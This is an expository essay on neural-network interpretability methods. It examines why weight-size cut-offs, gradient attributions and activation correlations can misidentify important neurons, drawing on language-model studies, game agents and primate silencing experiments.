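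If ten weights equal 1.0 and the other 54 are 0.1 or −0.1, the mean rises to 0.156 and the standard deviation to 0.37. Each large weight then scores only about 2.25, so a cut-off of 3 misses all ten, even though they are ten times the size of the others. Six large weights are enough to cause this, since each scores just under 3. With 14, the score falls to 1.85 and a cut-off of 2 misses them as well.

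A single extreme weight can also make a z-score cut-off miss other large weights. If one of the four large weights in the first case is 10 instead of 1.0, its z-score is 7.8 and the z-scores of the other three drop from 3.6 to 0.6. Rescaling a ReLU neuron can produce this change without affecting any of the agent's choices.

A median-based score is much less sensitive to such values. It replaces the mean with the median, and the standard deviation with the median absolute deviation (MAD), the median distance from the median:

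robust z = (w − median) / (1.4826 · MAD)

The factor 1.4826 makes the result match an ordinary z-score when the weights follow a normal distribution. In both examples the median is 0.1 and the MAD is 0.2, so the large weights score 3.04 whether there are four or ten. The score stays at 3.04 for up to 30 large weights out of 64, but it only just passes a cut-off of 3 and would fail one of 3.5.

The median-based score makes more false selections than the ordinary one when the tails are heavy. From 64 weights of Laplace noise, an ordinary cut-off of 3 selects 0.9 on average and the median-based one selects 2.9. The median-based score also fails if more than half of the weights are identical, because the formula divides by the MAD, which is then zero. This can happen when pruning has set most of the weights to zero.

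Another option is to drop standard deviations. Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, trained a simple classifier to predict a property of a word, such as its part of speech, from the activations of a translation or language model. They ranked neurons by the absolute size of the classifier's weights and kept the top ones until their combined absolute weight reached a chosen share of the total. These weights belong to the added classifier, not to the model's own output. In the examples above, a share of 50 per cent would keep 14 neurons when four are large and eight when ten are large. Masking doesn't affect this rule, but the choice of share is as arbitrary as a cut-off of 3.

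### The comparison set

Whether a weight passes a z-score cut-off depends on which other weights it is compared with. Suppose the weights to Left and the weights to Fire both have a mean of zero, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.1 respectively. A weight of 1.0 to Left has a z-score of 2.0 among the weights to Left, and a weight of 0.3 to Fire has a z-score of 3.0 among the weights to Fire. If the two sets are equally large, pooling them gives a standard deviation of 0.36, which changes the z-scores to 2.8 for the weight to Left and 0.8 for the weight to Fire. A cut-off of 2.5 therefore selects the neuron connected to Fire if z-scores are computed separately for each action, and the neuron connected to Left if they are computed over the whole layer.

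Z-scores can reasonably be computed over each action's weights separately or over all actions' weights pooled together. Computing them separately picks out neurons whose weights are unusual among the inputs to that action. Pooling keeps the sizes of weights to different actions comparable, which matters because the agent chooses by comparing the actions' scores. But if one action's weights are much more widely spread than the others', most of the selections will come from that action.

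One can also compute z-scores within a single neuron's output weights, to see which action it favours. This works poorly in games because there are so few actions. With four actions, no z-score can exceed 1.5, and with two, as in Blackjack, the z-scores are always 0.71 and −0.71 unless the weights are equal. Language models have tens of thousands of outputs, so the shape of the distribution is informative. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* describes late-layer neurons that strongly raise the logits of a small set of related tokens, such as years, and leave most others nearly unchanged. Other neurons lower the logits of such a set. The paper identifies both kinds by the heavy tails of their effects on the vocabulary and distinguishes them by the direction of the skew.

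*Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) flattens the weight matrices of image classifiers into a single list, takes absolute values, and sorts them into ten intervals. That is reasonable for studying size alone, but it hides whether a weight raises or lowers an action's score. Taking absolute values also changes what a cut-off means. For normally distributed noise, a cut-off of 3 on the absolute values selects any weight more than 2.6 of the original standard deviations from zero. On average, that is 0.59 of 64 weights, compared with 0.17 for the same cut-off on signed weights.

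### Correcting for many comparisons

A stricter cut-off is the standard way to reduce the chance that weights pass by luck. The Bonferroni correction sets one by dividing the accepted error rate by the number of comparisons. To keep the chance of any false selection at about 5 per cent, the cut-off for normally distributed weights must be 3.36 for 64 neurons and one action, 3.7 for 64 neurons and four actions, and 4.5 for 512 neurons and 18 actions.

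The Benjamini-Hochberg correction is more lenient and limits the expected share of false selections among the selected weights. The researcher converts each z-score into a p-value, the probability of a score at least that extreme under pure noise, and sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With n comparisons, the researcher then finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most 0.05k/n, and selects the weights with the k smallest p-values.

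In the masking example with four large weights, each large weight has a p-value of about 0.0003 and passes both corrections. The ten weights with scores of 2.25 have p-values of about 0.024, and none passes because the Benjamini-Hochberg limit for the tenth is 0.0078. A correction prevents false selections but can't recover weights that the standard deviation has masked.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that a correction for multiple comparisons would probably remove the weak correlations in its random BERT model. Such a correction can't help when an effect is large compared with chance but no larger than in a network with random weights, because it adjusts only for the number of comparisons and doesn't change the assumed model of chance.

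### What the weights should be compared with

A p-value requires a null hypothesis, which describes what the data would look like if there were nothing to find. It isn't obvious what the null hypothesis should be for weights. The researcher has the exact value of every weight in the layer, so there is no sampling error, and no test is needed to establish that a weight of 0.37 is larger than one of 0.36.

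The normal distribution is a convenient null for weights but rarely the natural one. Many networks start training with weights drawn uniformly from an interval around zero, and such weights never lie more than 1.73 standard deviations from the interval's centre. Against this null, almost any z-score above 2 is significant, but it indicates only that training changed the weights.

Random directions give a more specific comparison. A direction is a fixed mixture of neurons, with coefficients u_j whose squares add up to 1. One unit of activity along it changes the action's score by Σ_j u_j w_aj. Over all random directions, this quantity has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of √(Σ_j w_aj² / n), so the comparison for a single neuron is

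w_aj / √(Σ_i w_ai² / n)

This is almost a z-score, but it doesn't subtract the mean. The large weights in the masking examples score 3.7 when there are four of them and 2.5 when there are ten, so the masking remains. A high score means that the neuron has a stronger connection to the action than a typical mixture of neurons in the same layer. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* uses random directions in this way to judge whether neurons' output weights are unusually well suited to switching off the model's attention heads.

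Retraining a network tests whether a finding depends on one training run. Training can put the same function anywhere in a layer, so neuron 28 in one agent need not correspond to neuron 28 in another. Researchers therefore have to match neurons by what activates them. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* did this for five copies of a model trained from different random seeds. Its main criterion for a close match was a correlation at least 0.5 higher than with random mixtures of neurons. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in one copy met it. These neurons typically had large weights, so weight size is some evidence of which neurons recur.

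The weights that count as outliers can differ between copies of the same model. Kovaleva and colleagues found that two published copies of BERT-base had outliers in different positions and with different signs. When they trained their own copy of BERT-medium, one dimension passed the cut-off instead of two. A rule based on weight size can also fail when applied to a different model. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) reports that the neurons that regulate a language model's confidence have larger output weights than other neurons in GPT-2 but smaller ones in Llama-3-8B, so the study didn't use large weights to find them.

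For an agent, a useful null would be a set of networks with the same architecture and training procedure, but with rewards unrelated to their actions. The researcher records the largest absolute z-score in each. If b of N such networks match or exceed the largest score in the real agent, the p-value is

p = (b + 1) / (N + 1)

Taking the largest score from each network already corrects for testing many neurons and actions. Reaching a p-value of 0.05 requires at least 19 null networks, which takes little compute for Blackjack but a lot for Atari.

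If a neuron passes this test, and a matching neuron passes it in every retrained agent, then training reliably gives some neuron an unusually strong connection to the action. But whether that neuron causes any choice also depends on its activations, which the test doesn't measure. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists this type of error, in which "the quantity measured is not the one the claim is about".

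### Drawing up a shortlist

A cut-off can still be useful for deciding which neurons to test. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* examined neurons with large weights because these were expected to be important. Most were uninteresting and responded mainly to the marker at the start of a text, but the list also led to the neuron that regulates confidence, and the paper then tested that neuron's role by intervention.

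In a layer of 64 neurons there is little need for a shortlist, because a researcher can switch off every neuron in turn. A shortlist is more useful for testing groups, because 64 neurons form 2,016 pairs and 41,664 triples, and 512 neurons form 130,816 pairs. If a list is needed, taking the ten highest-ranked neurons avoids the ceiling and masking problems of a z-score cut-off, and ranking by contrast times the standard deviation of the activation avoids most of the problems with raw weights.

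The shortlist has to be tested on fresh data. For attention heads in language models, *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) requires that ablating the selected heads have a larger effect than ablating matched controls, on data not used to select them. For an agent, this means switching off the listed neurons in new states and comparing the result with switching off unlisted ones. If switching off some of the unlisted neurons changes as many actions, either the cut-off was in the wrong place or weight size was the wrong thing to rank by.

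## Experiments that compare the size of a weight with its effect

Ranking by weight size is useful only if large weights tend to have large effects. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) tested this in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, using a model small enough to score every connection. The model takes a text as input and assigns a logit to each of 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words) that could come next. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities, so the model resembles a policy network with 4,096 actions.

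### Virtual weights

The model has one layer and 2.9 million parameters, with no biases or normalisation. Each input token enters as a vector of 256 numbers, and the attention heads and neurons add their own vectors to it. The logit of an output token is the dot product of this sum and a separate vector for that output token.

No stored parameter connects the input token "IN" to the output token "E". But the direct connection between them is easy to calculate:

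v_ij = Σ_k e_ik u_jk

Here e_i is the input token's list, u_j is the output token's list, and v_ij is the amount by which input i directly raises the logit of output j. Turner and colleagues call v_ij a virtual weight.

Single neurons in language models often respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers replaced the 1,024 neurons with 4,096 "features" from a transcoder. A transcoder is a separate network trained to reproduce the neurons' combined output with units that respond to fewer things. Virtual weights connect the tokens, their positions in the text, the features and the logits. There are 331 million virtual weights, over 100 times the number of parameters in the model.

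Training adjusts only 2.9 million numbers, so it can't set 331 million independently. At most 256 lists of 256 numbers can be perpendicular to one another, so many of the 4,096 tokens end up connected whether or not the connection is useful. Olah, Turner and Conerly had studied these by-products, called interference weights, in toy models (*A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, 2025). Turner and colleagues looked for them in a model trained on real text, and defined them as connections that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

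### Effectiveness and helpfulness

A weight's effectiveness is an estimate of how much the output probabilities would change without it. Write a for the list of amounts that the weight adds to the logits, and p for the output probabilities. Then

effectiveness = ½ E[Var_p(a)]

E is the average over the text, and Var_p is the variance of the amounts in a, with each token counted in proportion to its probability. The result approximates the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, in nats. If a weight added the same amount to every logit, the variance would be zero, which is correct because the probabilities would not change.

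For a weight w from a source with activation s to a single logit j, the formula becomes

effectiveness = ½ w² E[s² p_j (1 − p_j)]

A large weight therefore has little effect if its source is rarely active, or if token j is almost impossible or almost certain whenever the source is active.

Helpfulness is the average rise in the model's loss when someone removes the weight. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. For weights into a logit, there is an exact formula:

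helpfulness = E[ln(1 − p_j(1 − e^(−sw))) + s w · 1(j comes next)]

The last factor is 1 when j is the correct token and 0 otherwise. If w is positive and j is wrong, only the logarithm remains. It is negative, so the weight did harm.

Turner and colleagues estimated the effectiveness of all the virtual weights on about 537 million tokens. A typical weight helps on some tokens and harms on others, so it takes a lot of text to find out which effect is larger. They therefore measured helpfulness only for selected weights and random samples.

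### The largest weight from "IN"

The model can complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE by predicting "E" after "IN". But the largest virtual weight from "IN" to any logit is the one to "utions". In the training text, "utions" never follows "IN", so whenever this weight changes the probabilities, it makes the prediction worse. It rarely changes them much, because other paths through the model make "utions" very unlikely after "IN". It is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from the same token.

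When the weights from "IN" are ranked by effectiveness, "T" comes first and "E" second, and the other top tokens are also plausible upper-case endings. The median weight from "IN" is about a third of the size of the largest, but the median effectiveness is only 1/10,000 of the highest. Weights of similar size can therefore have very different effects.

In other cases, the largest weights are the useful ones. One feature responds to Chinese text, and its largest weights connect it to the East Asian full stop and to the bytes that begin Chinese characters. Ranking the weights by effectiveness instead of size hardly changes the list. The feature's most negative weights lower the logits of tokens such as " European", which also makes sense.

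One feature responds mainly to the ends of French and other European words. Its largest weights lead to Arabic-script tokens and are ineffective and harmful. Ranking the weights by effectiveness moves these down the list, but some harmful weights remain among the helpful ones near the top.

The effects of large weights can also cancel. One feature is active on line breaks in computer code, but its largest positive input weights are from inputs that represent position in the text. Attention heads also carry position information to this feature, and the two contributions nearly cancel, leaving a nearly constant input. The input weights with the most effect are the small one from the line break itself and the negative ones from other whitespace tokens, which keep the feature inactive on those tokens.

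### Pruning by size and by effectiveness

Turner and colleagues found helpful and harmful weights at every size across the whole model. They also sampled 1,111 weights across the range of effectiveness. Those of middling effectiveness were a mix of helpful and harmful, but the most effective were all helpful. In each family of connections, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Ranking by size produced a similar gap in some families but not in others.

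They then removed weights from the expanded model, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on new text:

| Share of virtual weights removed | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 0.011 |
| 85% | 0.070 |

Guessing uniformly among the tokens gives a loss of 8.32, and the trained model's loss is 3.38. Removing 70 per cent of the weights therefore undoes about 0.2 per cent of that improvement over guessing. Removing the smallest weights first did more damage at every stage, and also within each family of weights except the negative weights from features to logits.

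The remaining 30 per cent is still about 99 million weights, far too many to read. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6 per cent had a positive average helpfulness, but most of the total benefit came from a small minority. Turner and colleagues estimate that keeping 2.4 per cent of the weights would preserve 90 per cent of that benefit.

### What carries over to an agent

The formula for effectiveness applies directly to the last layer of a policy network. An intervention on a neuron changes its contributions to all the actions at once, so it makes sense to score all of its output weights together. With two actions, the score is

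effectiveness_j = ½ k_j² E[h_j² p(1 − p)]

where k_j is the neuron's weight contrast, h_j is its activation and p is the probability of either action. This is the square of contrast times activation, weighted by how undecided the agent is. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when both actions are equally likely and close to zero when the agent is almost certain.

Applying a softmax to the four-neuron agent's scores, which favour Left by 0.5, gives Left a probability of 0.62. The formula gives 0 for A and B, 0.47 for C and 0.26 for D. The estimates for C and D are close to the exact KL divergences from setting each neuron to zero, which are 0.47 and 0.22. If other inputs raised Left's lead to 4, C's score would fall to about 0.04. Scoring single weights would be misleading here, because on its own A's weight to Left would score 0.47, although removing A changes nothing.

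Rescaling a neuron does not change the score, and inactive neurons and weights that are equal across actions do not add to it. Because the score measures the effect of removing a neuron, it still counts neurons with a constant activation, and it is high for two neurons that always cancel each other.

A Q-network that takes the highest-scoring action has no probabilities to put into the formula, so the researcher has to count changed choices instead.

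Helpfulness is harder to measure in an agent than in a language model, because a game doesn't supply a correct action for each state the way a text supplies a correct next token. The nearest equivalent is how much removing the weight lowers the agent's average reward. Measuring this requires playing many games, and the altered agent may reach different states from the original.

Harmful large weights may also be rarer in an agent's last layer. With 512 neurons and 18 actions, each output weight is a parameter that training can change independently. Turner and colleagues see no reason why the weight from "IN" to "utions" would be large if training had set the virtual weights directly. With so few actions, each is also a plausible choice more often than a typical token in a vocabulary of 4,096. No published study appears to have made these measurements on a game-playing agent.

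### The " an" neuron

Two earlier findings in language models show that neurons with striking output weights can behave very differently from one another. *We Found An Neuron in GPT-2*, the write-up of a hackathon project, is about how GPT-2 Large chooses between " a" and " an". The researchers used a text about someone who picks a pear from a pear tree, then climbs an apple tree and picks something. The model gave " an" a probability of 64 per cent. When they changed the apple tree to a lemon tree, it favoured " a".

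They then used activation patching, running the lemon text and replacing the activation of one neuron at a time in layer 31 with its activation from the apple text. The gap between the logits of " an" and " a" differed between the two texts, and patching neuron 892 alone restored 50 per cent of that difference. Patching the whole layer restored 49 per cent, so the layer's other neurons contributed nothing overall.

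The researchers examined the output weights only after this. The neuron's direct connection to " an" was stronger than its connection to any other token, and stronger than any other neuron's connection to " an". In about 10 million tokens of varied text, the model predicted " an" more often when the neuron was more active. For this neuron, the weights, the correlation and the intervention are consistent with one another, though the intervention used a single pair of texts.

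Starting from the weights worked less well. A neuron with an exceptionally strong connection to " though" also had a strong connection to " however", and its activity was a poor guide to when the model would predict " though". The researchers then looked for pairs of a neuron and a token in which each had its strongest connection to the other. In the five clearest pairs, the neuron's activity correlated strongly with predictions of the token. The researchers didn't report patching these neurons, and they noted that later layers could cancel a neuron's contribution.

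More recent work has looked at what happens before this last step. The right article depends on a noun that the model hasn't produced yet. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) identified features that represent the coming noun, and ablating them made models worse at the cases that need "an". Strengthening these features while holding all the others fixed had too small a direct effect to account for their importance, so much of their influence apparently passes through features that promote "a" or "an". *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) also found that information about the noun's first sound causally affects the choice of article. A neuron like 892, whose output weights show only which token it promotes, can therefore be a real cause of " an" while the reason for choosing " an" lies in earlier layers.

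### Confidence neurons

The confidence neurons that Stolfo and colleagues studied have large output weights but hardly any direct effect on the scores of particular tokens, because they act through the divisor of the final normalisation. The researchers took the large weights as a sign that the neurons were important, since training penalises large weights and would probably have shrunk these if they were useless. The neurons did turn out to be important, but the researchers couldn't tell what they do from the size of their weights. The researchers also found such neurons in larger models, up to LLaMA2 7B.

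Baroni and colleagues have since confirmed how these neurons work by removing the normalisation's changing divisors from GPT-2 Medium. The same three neurons still stood out for their large weights and their even effect across tokens. Replacing their activations with averages had raised the loss in the original model, but now it left the loss unchanged. Ordinary retraining with the normalisation left in place weakened the effect of this replacement but didn't remove it.

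Stolfo and colleagues found that these neurons lower the model's confidence when it is repeating an earlier passage, which limits its loss if the repetition stops. Attention heads that copy earlier text influence the neurons, so *Context Copying Modulation* investigated whether the neurons also regulate copying. In a policy network with normalisation before its output, such a neuron could make the agent's actions more or less random without changing its preferred action.

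### Rankings that include activity

Effectiveness describes a weight's role over a large body of text. To explain a single choice, researchers use scores that take less compute. The simplest is the output weight times the activation, which is called direct logit attribution in language models and covers only the direct effect.

Attribution patching also covers paths through later neurons. It needs two inputs, x and x′, such as the apple text and the lemon text, and estimates what would happen to the margin if a neuron took its value from x′:

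estimated change = (∂m/∂h_j) · (h_j(x′) − h_j(x))

The first factor is the gradient, the rate at which the margin changes as the neuron's activation changes. One backward pass, the calculation also used in training, gives the gradients of all the neurons at once, whereas real activation patching needs a separate run for each neuron.

The estimate is exact for a last-layer neuron in a plain network, because the gradient of the margin is the weight contrast, but it can be badly wrong for an earlier neuron. Neuron E, which feeds neurons B and C in the four-neuron agent, has an activation of 2 and a gradient of 0.4. If E falls to 0, the estimated change in the margin is −0.8, which is correct. If E rises to 4, the estimate is +0.8 but the true change is +4.8, because B becomes active once E passes 3.33.

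Integrated gradients reduces this error by averaging the gradient over points between the two values. Over the whole path from 2 to 4, E's average gradient is 2.4, which gives the correct 4.8. But researchers use a limited number of points, and ten evenly spaced points ending at 4 would give 5.6.

*RelP* (2025) changes the gradient instead. It treats each nonlinear operation as multiplication by a fixed number, set by the current input, and needs only one backward pass. This helps in language models, but in a plain ReLU network it gives the same result as the ordinary gradient, because a ReLU already multiplies its input by 0 or 1.

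### Circuits of about 100 neurons

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) used these scores to find the neurons behind a simple grammatical choice. Llama 3.1 8B, which has about 459,000 neurons, had to continue a sentence with a verb that agrees with its subject, such as "are" after "The parents". The researchers measured the difference between the logits of the correct and incorrect verb forms, which is equivalent to a margin between two actions. They scored neurons on 300 pairs of sentences, selected the highest-scoring neurons as the "circuit", and tested it on 40 new pairs.

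They made two causal checks, both using mean ablation, which sets a neuron to its average activation. In the first, they ablated every neuron outside the circuit and measured how much of the logit difference survived:

faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_none) / (m_full − m_none)

Here m_full is the logit difference in the intact model, and m_none is the difference with all neurons ablated. A perfect circuit scores 1. In the second check, called completeness, they ablated the circuit and kept the other neurons. The score uses the same formula, with the new logit difference in place of m_circuit, and a perfect circuit scores 0. The first check tests whether the circuit is sufficient, and the second tests whether it is necessary.

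About 100 neurons were enough to control the choice of verb, and with about 200 both scores were nearly perfect. RelP found better circuits than integrated gradients and used one backward pass instead of ten. The circuits include only neurons, and the attention heads stayed active throughout, so the 200 neurons are only part of the mechanism.

Arora and colleagues also traced how the chat version of the model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. The method returned 257 neurons. The researchers picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". They then multiplied each group's activations by a number between −4 and 4. For five of the six groups, this changed the model's top answer in the expected way. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, for instance, the model named capitals of other states. Scaling the "state" group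 didn't change the top answer, despite the group's high scores and fitting description.

They tested one "say a capital" neuron on all 50 questions in their set, multiplying its activation by values from 0 to 2. On most questions, this could switch the top answer from the capital to the state. A single neuron can therefore be decisive in a model of this size, at least for a narrow type of question.

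It is less clear how far such a list applies beyond the inputs used to make it. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, scored neurons in five language models on six tasks, with 1,000 examples per task, and listed the top 10 per cent for each example. Neurons listed for at least half of a task's examples made up only about 4 per cent of a typical example's list. For whole attention heads and layers of neurons, the figure was 78 or 89 per cent, depending on the scoring method.

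On most tasks, removing the few recurring neurons reduced accuracy more than removing the same number of random neurons, and it harmed performance on their own task far more than on other tasks. But the lists also depended on the method. For the same task, only 16 per cent of the neurons listed by either RelP or a version of integrated gradients were listed by both. Two researchers could therefore name largely different neurons for the same behaviour, and each could show that removing their own set harms performance.

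### Errors in the gradient estimate

Several studies have compared the estimates with real activation patching. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found that the estimates explained only 27 per cent of the variation in the true effects of connections between components, and were on average about twice as large as the true effects. *AtP* (2024) identified two ways the method misses important components. An attention head may focus so strongly on one token that small changes have almost no effect, which makes the gradient close to zero. A component may also have positive and negative effects that nearly cancel in the estimate but not in reality.

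*RelP* reports how well each method's estimates correlate with the true effects on sentences where the model has to supply the right name. For the outputs of the neuron layers in GPT-2 Large, the correlation was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. For attention outputs in GPT-2 Small, attribution patching had the higher correlation, at 0.979 compared with 0.962 for RelP.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, investigated where the error comes from. Gradients assume that the margin changes in a straight line, and the largest part of the error comes from its curvature. This curvature arises mainly in the layers after the patched component. A correction based only on the component's own curvature gave errors above 750 per cent, worse than no correction. Their correction uses the curvature of the whole network, calculated at several points along the path.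 The table gives the average error for the five most important components, as a percentage of the range of true effects:

| Model and task | Attribution patching | With five-step correction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, supplying a name | 18.1 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supplying a name | 19.8 | 3.5 |
| GPT-2, choosing a larger number | 44.1 | 23.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, recalling a fact | 51.7 | 40.7 |
| Pythia-410M, recalling a fact | 68.7 | 64.4 |

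Errors of this size can hide an important component. One attention head in GPT-2 had the seventh-largest true effect on supplying the name, but attribution patching ranked it 27th. A single correction step moved it to 12th.

Baroni and colleagues found that attribution patching was no more accurate in GPT-2 Small after they removed normalisation, which had seemed a likely source of the error.

Zhang and Wang also use the curvature to flag unreliable estimates. Their score is half the size of the curvature term divided by the size of the original estimate:

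R = |δᵀHδ| / (2 |estimate|)

Here δ is the change in activation and H is the matrix of second derivatives. A value of R near 1 means that the error may be as large as the estimate. The method assumes smooth activation functions, as in most language models. A plain ReLU network consists of straight pieces joined at corners, so its second derivatives are zero except at the corners. For neuron E, R is 0 even though the estimate for a rise to 4 misses five sixths of the true change.

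Attribution patching estimates can be corrected without second derivatives by patching a few components exactly to measure their true effects, then using the errors found there to correct the estimates for the rest. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) found that a few components account for most of the error and that each component's error is similar across texts of the same task. The method could work for a ReLU agent too, if the errors are as consistent across game states as they are across texts.

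## Neurons whose activity goes with the chosen action

The rankings so far all start from the network's weights. A researcher can instead record every neuron while the agent plays and pick out those whose activity correlates with the chosen action. Neuroscientists usually work this way because they can't read the weights out of a brain.

### Measures of association

The simplest measure is the Pearson correlation. Let h be the neuron's activation, and let y be 1 on steps where the agent takes the action in question and 0 on all other steps. Then

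r = Cov(h, y) / (SD(h) · SD(y))

The result lies between −1 and 1. A neuron whose average activation is the same with and without the action scores zero.

The Fisher ratio compares the gap between a neuron's average activations for two actions with the spread of its activation within each action:

F = (μ_a − μ_b)² / (σ_a² + σ_b²)

Here μ_a and σ_a are the mean and standard deviation of the activation on steps where the agent takes action a. Versions for three or more actions compare the spread of these means across actions with the typical spread of the activation within an action.

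Information gain measures how much of the uncertainty about the action disappears once we know roughly how active the neuron is. The researcher sorts the activations into bins and calculates

IG = H(Y) − Σ_b P(b) H(Y | b)

H(Y) is the entropy of the action in bits, P(b) is the share of steps that fall into bin b, and H(Y | b) is the entropy of the action within that bin. The measure also detects relationships that do not show up in the averages, such as a neuron that is moderately active before one action and either silent or very active before the other.

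A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that learns to predict something from the activations of many neurons at once. The researcher trains it on some states and tests it on others. If it is accurate on the test states, the activations contain the information in a form that a simple classifier can extract.

All four measures can give a high score to a neuron that has no effect on the choice. Neuron A in the four-neuron agent has a weight of 2.0 to both Left and Right, so setting it to zero never changes a choice between them. Suppose the agent goes left in half of all states. Suppose also that A has an activation of 1 in 90 per cent of those states and in 10 per cent of the states where the agent goes right, and an activation of 0 in the rest. Its correlation with going left is then 0.8, its Fisher ratio is 3.6, and its information gain is 0.53 bits out of a possible 1. A probe that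 uses only A's activation predicts the action correctly 90 per cent of the time.

### The state drives both

Suppose neurons A and C both detect a wall on the agent's right, and C's weights favour Left. The wall activates A and, through C, makes the agent go left, so A's activity predicts the action without contributing to it. The wall is a confounder, a common cause of A's activity and the action. Recording more steps makes the estimate of the correlation more precise but doesn't remove the confounding.

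The usual way to control for a confounder, here the state, is to compare cases in which it is the same. In a network without internal randomness, however, the same state always produces the same activations and scores, so neither the neuron's activity nor the preferred action varies. A policy network still picks its action at random, but it does so after computing the scores, so only the action varies. Within a single state, therefore, even a neuron that completely determines the scores shows no correlation with the action.

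A researcher can instead hold part of the state fixed, for example by comparing only Pong frames in which the ball is in the same place. This removes the influence of the ball's position but not of anything else that varies in the picture.

In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) encountered this problem in robot policies that receive camera images and a written instruction. An object and its location varied together in training, so a feature that is active when the arm reaches for a can of soup could represent either the soup or its location. To separate the two, they recorded a network's activations during one task and copied them into the network during another task with a different scene. The policy π0.5 then followed the path of the recorded task in 99.6 per cent of 1,968 episodes. Two other policies did so in only 52.1 and 57.0 per cent of episodes.

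They also tried this on a real robot arm, after moving the object 10 to 15 centimetres from its place in the recording. In all 50 trials the arm went to the old position, where it picked up the wrong block or, if there was no block, closed on nothing. The copied activity was tied to a location, although it would have correlated equally well with the object.

### Silencing a brain area that tracks decisions

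Brains are noisier than most artificial neural networks. A monkey that sees the same picture twice may choose differently, and its neurons may fire at different rates. Neuroscientists can therefore hold the stimulus fixed and still test whether a neuron's firing rate correlates with the choice. Their measure, choice probability, compares two trials that had the same stimulus but ended in different choices. It is the chance that someone who knows only the neuron's firing rates could tell which trial led to which choice. Guessing gives 0.5.

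*Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream* (Katz, Yates and colleagues, 2016) tested whether a high choice probability means that neurons are needed for the decision. Rhesus macaques judged the overall direction of a moving pattern and reported it by looking at one of two targets. The researchers recorded from the middle temporal area (MT), which responds to the direction of motion, and from the lateral intraparietal area (LIP). Activity in LIP rises or falls gradually as the evidence for one target builds up, so many neuroscientists thought LIP computed the decision. The average choice probability was 0.54 in MT and 0.70 in LIP.

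The researchers then injected muscimol, a drug that silences neurons, and used electrodes to confirm that it had worked. Silencing MT in six sessions reduced the monkeys' sensitivity to the direction of motion by 68.5 per cent. Silencing LIP in 21 sessions reduced it by 3.7 per cent, which was statistically indistinguishable from no change. Silencing LIP did make the monkeys choose targets on the side opposite the injection less often in another task, in which they could look at either of two remembered targets. The monkeys could therefore judge motion without LIP, even though its activity was much more strongly correlated with their choices than MT's was.

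Activity in LIP may follow a decision made elsewhere in the brain. In a plain network, the action can't influence the activations that produced it, but it influences the next state. An agent that has been moving left for several frames will see whatever is on the left, and a neuron that responds to this will be active while the agent is still moving left.

Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022), in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*, challenged the conclusion that LIP plays no part. They silenced about 1.5 times as much of the area as Katz and colleagues had, in four monkeys. In the first 100 trials, all four chose the target opposite the silenced side less often. In most sessions this bias had nearly gone by trial 500, although the neurons were still silent, so other neurons had apparently taken over. Jeurissen and colleagues therefore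 write that "causation does not imply necessity". Katz and colleagues had looked for compensation and found none, but Jeurissen and colleagues suspect that the earlier experiment silenced only a fraction of the relevant neurons. That experiment still shows that a high choice probability is a poor guide to how much silencing the neurons will impair performance.

Another way to use silencing is to measure the correlation again afterwards. *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex* compares choice probability before and after silencing local neurons, to separate the causal part of the signal from the rest. The equivalent for an agent would be to cut neuron A's output connections and let the agent keep playing, and neuron A's correlation with going left would still be 0.8.

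### Important neurons with no correlation

A neuron can also affect every action without its activity correlating with any of them. The simplest example is a neuron whose activity is constant. Its activity can't correlate with anything, but removing the neuron may change many choices.

A neuron can vary a great deal and still show no correlation. Suppose two neurons in an earlier layer, P and Q, are each either 0 or 1, independently and equally often. The agent goes left when exactly one of them is active and right otherwise. Two ReLU neurons in the next layer are enough to compute this, because

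relu(P + Q) − 2 · relu(P + Q − 1)

equals 1 when exactly one is active and 0 otherwise. P is active in half of the states where the agent goes left and in half of those where it goes right. Its correlation, Fisher ratio and information gain are all zero. But setting P to zero reverses the action whenever P was active, which is half of the time for each action. Measuring P and Q together would reveal the relationship, as long as the method can handle combinations. A linear probe on P and Q can't do so reliably, because no straight line separates the two actions.

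### Three neurons that play Pong

The Pong agent with three active neurons in *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Scott Norton, contains a neuron of this kind. Its image-processing layers have random weights that never changed during training. Two trainable layers of 64 neurons follow. The second feeds a policy head, which gives the action scores, and a value head, which estimates future reward. The three active neurons are in the first trainable layer:

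| Neuron | Fisher ratio between actions | Correlation with the value estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | 0.724 | 0.513 |
| 47 | 0.801 | 0.277 |
| 54 | 0.014 | 0.516 |

Judged by its Fisher ratio, neuron 54's activity hardly differs between moving up, moving down and staying still. Yet removing this neuron cut the agent's score from +19.4 to +7.4. Pong scores run from −21 to +21, so the agent still won on average, but by a much smaller margin.

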